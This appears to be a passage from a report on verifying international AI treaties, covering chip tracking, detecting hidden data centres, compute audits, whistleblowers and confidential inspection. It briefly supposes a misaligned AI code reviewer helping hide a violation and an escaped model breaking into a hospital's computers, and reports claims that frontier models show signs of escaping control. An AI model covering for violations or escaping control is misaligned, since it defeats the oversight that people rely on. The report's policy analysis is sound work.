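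Someone also has to check that chips stay where their owners say they are. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips and install cameras, which inspectors could do immediately. Alternatively, a chip could prove its rough location by replying to servers around the world, since signals take longer to travel farther. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests the simpler method of asking owners at short notice to send back particular chips. An owner who had smuggled those chips abroad would have trouble producing them.

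### Finding a hidden data centre

A large data centre is hard to hide from satellites, mainly because of its cooling equipment. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000 H100s, the equipment resembles what a hospital or hotel might have. At 100, everything fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images and missed all four smaller ones.

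These results apply to data centres that nobody tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. It could even build one under the sea, though according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), satellites would have a good chance of spotting the construction work or the cable-laying ships.

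A developer could also cheat by splitting a training run between hundreds of small sites that exchange results over the internet. Parshall argues that electricity records could expose even a site with 16 H100s. Such a site uses about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes, whereas most businesses use much less after closing time. In a sample of buildings that used at least 50 kilowatts on average, fewer than 1% had demand this steady. The Canadian utility BC Hydro used similar methods against cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, at sites that used about as much power as 16 H100s, and reduced the theft by more than 80%.

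The cheat's best response would be to hide the chips in a factory that already uses a lot of power. Inspectors would then have to visit suspicious sites in person. In many of Parshall's scenarios, this would take around 30,000 inspections a year in the United States, roughly as many as the country's workplace safety agency carries out.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more doubtful about small sites, since millions of businesses use as much electricity as a hundred H100s. Parshall answers that few of them use it as steadily. But the methods in both papers depend on the utility's cooperation. The United States could examine its own grid this way, but unless China shared its records, it could learn about China's only through satellites and spies. Neither country's grid records would show a site that generated its own power off the grid.

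### Checking what the chips are doing

A declared data centre could still be training a forbidden model. Inspectors can count the chips and look for extra cables, but they can't see what the chips are computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as deployable now, but warns that they take a lot of labour and can't monitor continuously.

One way to verify an agreement is to keep accounts of computing time. A developer logs everything its chips do, and inspectors re-run a random sample of the work to see if they get the same results. If the developer had falsified 5% of the entries, an inspector who re-ran 60 of them would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. The inspector also has to check that the log covers all the time available on the chips, because a developer could leave forbidden work out of it. Power meters can help, since busy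 chips use more electricity than idle ones.

Monitoring devices could do some of this automatically. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes network taps that read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Other designs use security features built into the chips. These would give the clearest view, but each side would have to trust the company that made the chips. Chinese and American inspectors might each suspect that the other country's chips had been designed to report whatever their maker wanted. External devices, such as the taps, seem more promising for rivals because both governments could examine them before installation.

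Scher and Thiergart also like a cruder method, which limits how much data can flow between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal connections but a very slow connection to everything else. It could answer customers' questions, because answers are short, but it couldn't easily join a large training run, which requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data. Inspectors would need to check the cables but wouldn't need to see any code.

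In 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before anyone could use them. They thought one kind of tamper-resistant device could be ready in less than two years and added to existing chips. They also argued that access can often replace technology. For example, a country that can't yet trust a secure chip could station inspectors beside an ordinary one, if the other country lets them in.

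### Asking people and reviewing safety cases

Biopreparat's defectors revealed more than the treaty's official procedures did. An agreement on AI could make it easier for people to come forward. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the chemical weapons treaty allows, and compare their answers. Scher also lists lie detectors but acknowledges that scientists have not shown them to be reliable.

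Relying on insiders to report a secret project works better when more people know about it. If each person has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one will is 98% for a project with 200 people and 33% for one with 20. The true rate could be much lower in a country that punishes informants' families, or where staff believe they are protecting the nation. A company that replaces most of its researchers with AI would also have fewer potential informants.

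Checking compliance with a safety standard requires evidence about the model as well as the chips. Reviewers could read a developer's safety case, repeat some of its tests and look for mistakes in the argument. They would first have to check that they had the right model, since a developer could show them a safer one and use another. A secure area of a chip could help by running only code that both sides had approved and confirming that the tested model's weights matched those in use.

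This would confirm that a developer reported its results honestly, but a model with good results might still be unsafe. Scher and Thiergart chose limits on training as their main example partly because researchers understand AI safety too poorly to verify safety cases easily. Reviewers could see all the evidence in a safety case and still disagree, whereas a count of chips has a right answer.

### Algorithms and internal use

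A better algorithm can be written down in a notebook, so it is harder to detect than chips, which take up space and use power. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half were developed with less computing power than eight H100s. Eight H100s is half of MIRI's limit for unmonitored chips, and Scher knows of no method that could find every group of chips that small.

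A secret discovery matters because it lets a developer do more within every other limit. If an algorithm made training ten times more efficient, a developer could stay within a limit of 10²⁴ operations and train a model that would previously have required 10²⁵. Inspectors who counted the developer's chips correctly would find no violation.

Researchers can't do everything on eight chips, though, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A serious attempt to reach the frontier eventually needs more computing power, which makes it easier to detect. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people worldwide have the necessary skills. Scher guesses that a legal ban would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, mostly because people and investors would obey the law or fear getting caught, but he calls this figure speculative.

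Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support a ban on research. Auditors could work full-time in the leading companies, and an AI could search their code for forbidden experiments. Several employees from different departments might have to sign a statement that no such research was taking place. These measures suit known companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek much better than a secret government laboratory, which would not admit auditors.

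Internal deployment is hard to see for a different reason. A company's chips do much the same work whether a finished model is answering customers or thousands of copies of it are doing AI research for the company. A power meter may be able to distinguish training from use of a finished model, but it can't show who is using the model or why. To check a promise like the waiting period in Amodei's plan, inspectors would need records of what the model was asked to do, and those records contain some of the company's most valuable secrets.

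AIs that do research would be easier to monitor than human researchers in some respects. A company can record everything an AI does without violating its employees' privacy. But someone who steals or hides a capable model can copy it thousands of times, and the copies don't need salaries, visas or offices.

### Proof without giving away secrets

The United States rejected inspections of biological sites partly to protect its companies, and AI developers have more to protect. An inspector who sees a model's weights could steal the model, and one who sees the training code could copy years of research. Governments would also worry about military secrets. Yet an inspector who sees nothing sensitive may be unable to prove anything. In the race model discussed earlier, the ideal inspector confirmed a rival's precautions without revealing how strong the rival was, and several proposals try to do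 roughly that.

The main idea is to have a machine check the secret material and give people only the result. The two sides could build a small data centre that both had examined and both guarded. A developer would send it part of a training run, the computers there would repeat the work, and the inspectors would learn only whether the results matched. Similarly, an AI could read a company's code and report only whether it had found a forbidden experiment.

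Building a machine that both sides trust is difficult. A hidden flaw in the guarded data centre could leak a model to a rival or let a violation go undetected. The AI reading the code might be easy to trick, and if it were misaligned, it might help hide a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends that outside experts attack such systems before anyone relies on them. It also warns that a system powerful enough to monitor the world's AI chips could give whoever ran it too much power, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

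Rivals could also limit what they need to prove. Two American companies that wanted to confirm each other's 14-day wait could hire the same evaluator, who might already have access to both, to report only whether each had waited. If one broke the contract, the other could sue in an American court. The United States and China have no court that could settle such a case, so each would want its own people to see the evidence.

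### Smaller steps

Countries that aren't ready for inspections can start with confidence-building measures, modest steps that make rivals' behaviour more predictable. Cold War examples include telephone hotlines and invitations to watch military exercises. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that OpenAI held with the University of California, Berkeley, where participants proposed hotlines for AI crises, shared incident reports, joint exercises, and exchanges of safety tests. Governments often refuse to reveal what their technology can do, but Shoker and colleagues point out that they can share much safety research without revealing this.

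A hotline would help if an escaped American model broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, because a quick explanation might persuade Beijing that it was an accident. But the caller would have to know what happened, and OpenAI took days to connect the Hugging Face attack to its own models.

These steps are usually voluntary, which makes them easy to take but also weak evidence. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1987 to send each other annual reports on their laboratories and vaccine factories. Biopreparat, the secret Soviet bioweapons program, continued for several more years. A country willing to break a treaty will also file a false report unless somebody can compare the report with what is in the buildings.

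### Requests for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to help make slowing down possible. It had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and its website later listed 1,171. The letter says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks for an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

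The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The letter doesn't call for a slowdown yet, so people who disagreed about slowing down could all sign it. It also doesn't commit their companies to anything. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that laboratories should start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further and called for a slowdown.

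Britain wants to raise the subject at the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would rest on four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of criminals.

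Burnham told a parliamentary committee that Britain's AI Security Institute had warned him about companies using AI to build their next models (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute will propose standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The principle about independent experts could lead to verification, but Britain has not yet said who would choose the experts or whether they could see unreleased models. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that the plan needs the support of both the United States and China.

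China has recently sounded more concerned about AI. In November 2026 its economic planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. An essay that month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human control and that a rapid increase in AI's abilities could threaten human survival. Washington still can't treat these statements as proof of restraint, since a government planning to race in secret could publish the same essay. But they do make it harder to claim that Chinese officials have never considered the danger.

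### The argument that rivals won't pause

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." According to Axios, he added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

Scher and colleagues, who want development to stop, estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. This is a good argument against a long unilateral pause. Scher and colleagues also expect that, even if China joined, developers in other countries would catch up in a couple of years unless the agreement covered them too.

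Bessent's argument is weaker against a modest slowdown. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less advanced models to learn from and fewer new algorithms to steal. The United States might still lose part of its lead, since Chinese companies also do their own research, but less than Bessent's argument implies.

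Bessent's claim also combines two possibilities, that China might refuse to sign an agreement and that it might sign one and cheat. Verification can help with cheating, and it might make China more willing to sign if it showed that American companies were keeping their side. It can't help if China believes it will win the race, or if either government thinks the drawbacks of inspections would outweigh the benefits of the agreement. Nobody can find out which of these is true without negotiating. Meanwhile, a Chinese official who heard Bessent could reasonably conclude that the Americans won't pause either.

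Governments could develop the tools before they settle this question. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recommends in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that even a US government project to build AGI should fund research on verification, so that the government could choose an agreement later if AGI turned out to be too dangerous to build. Secure hardware takes years to develop, and inspectors would have to find every chip sold without tracking in the meantime.
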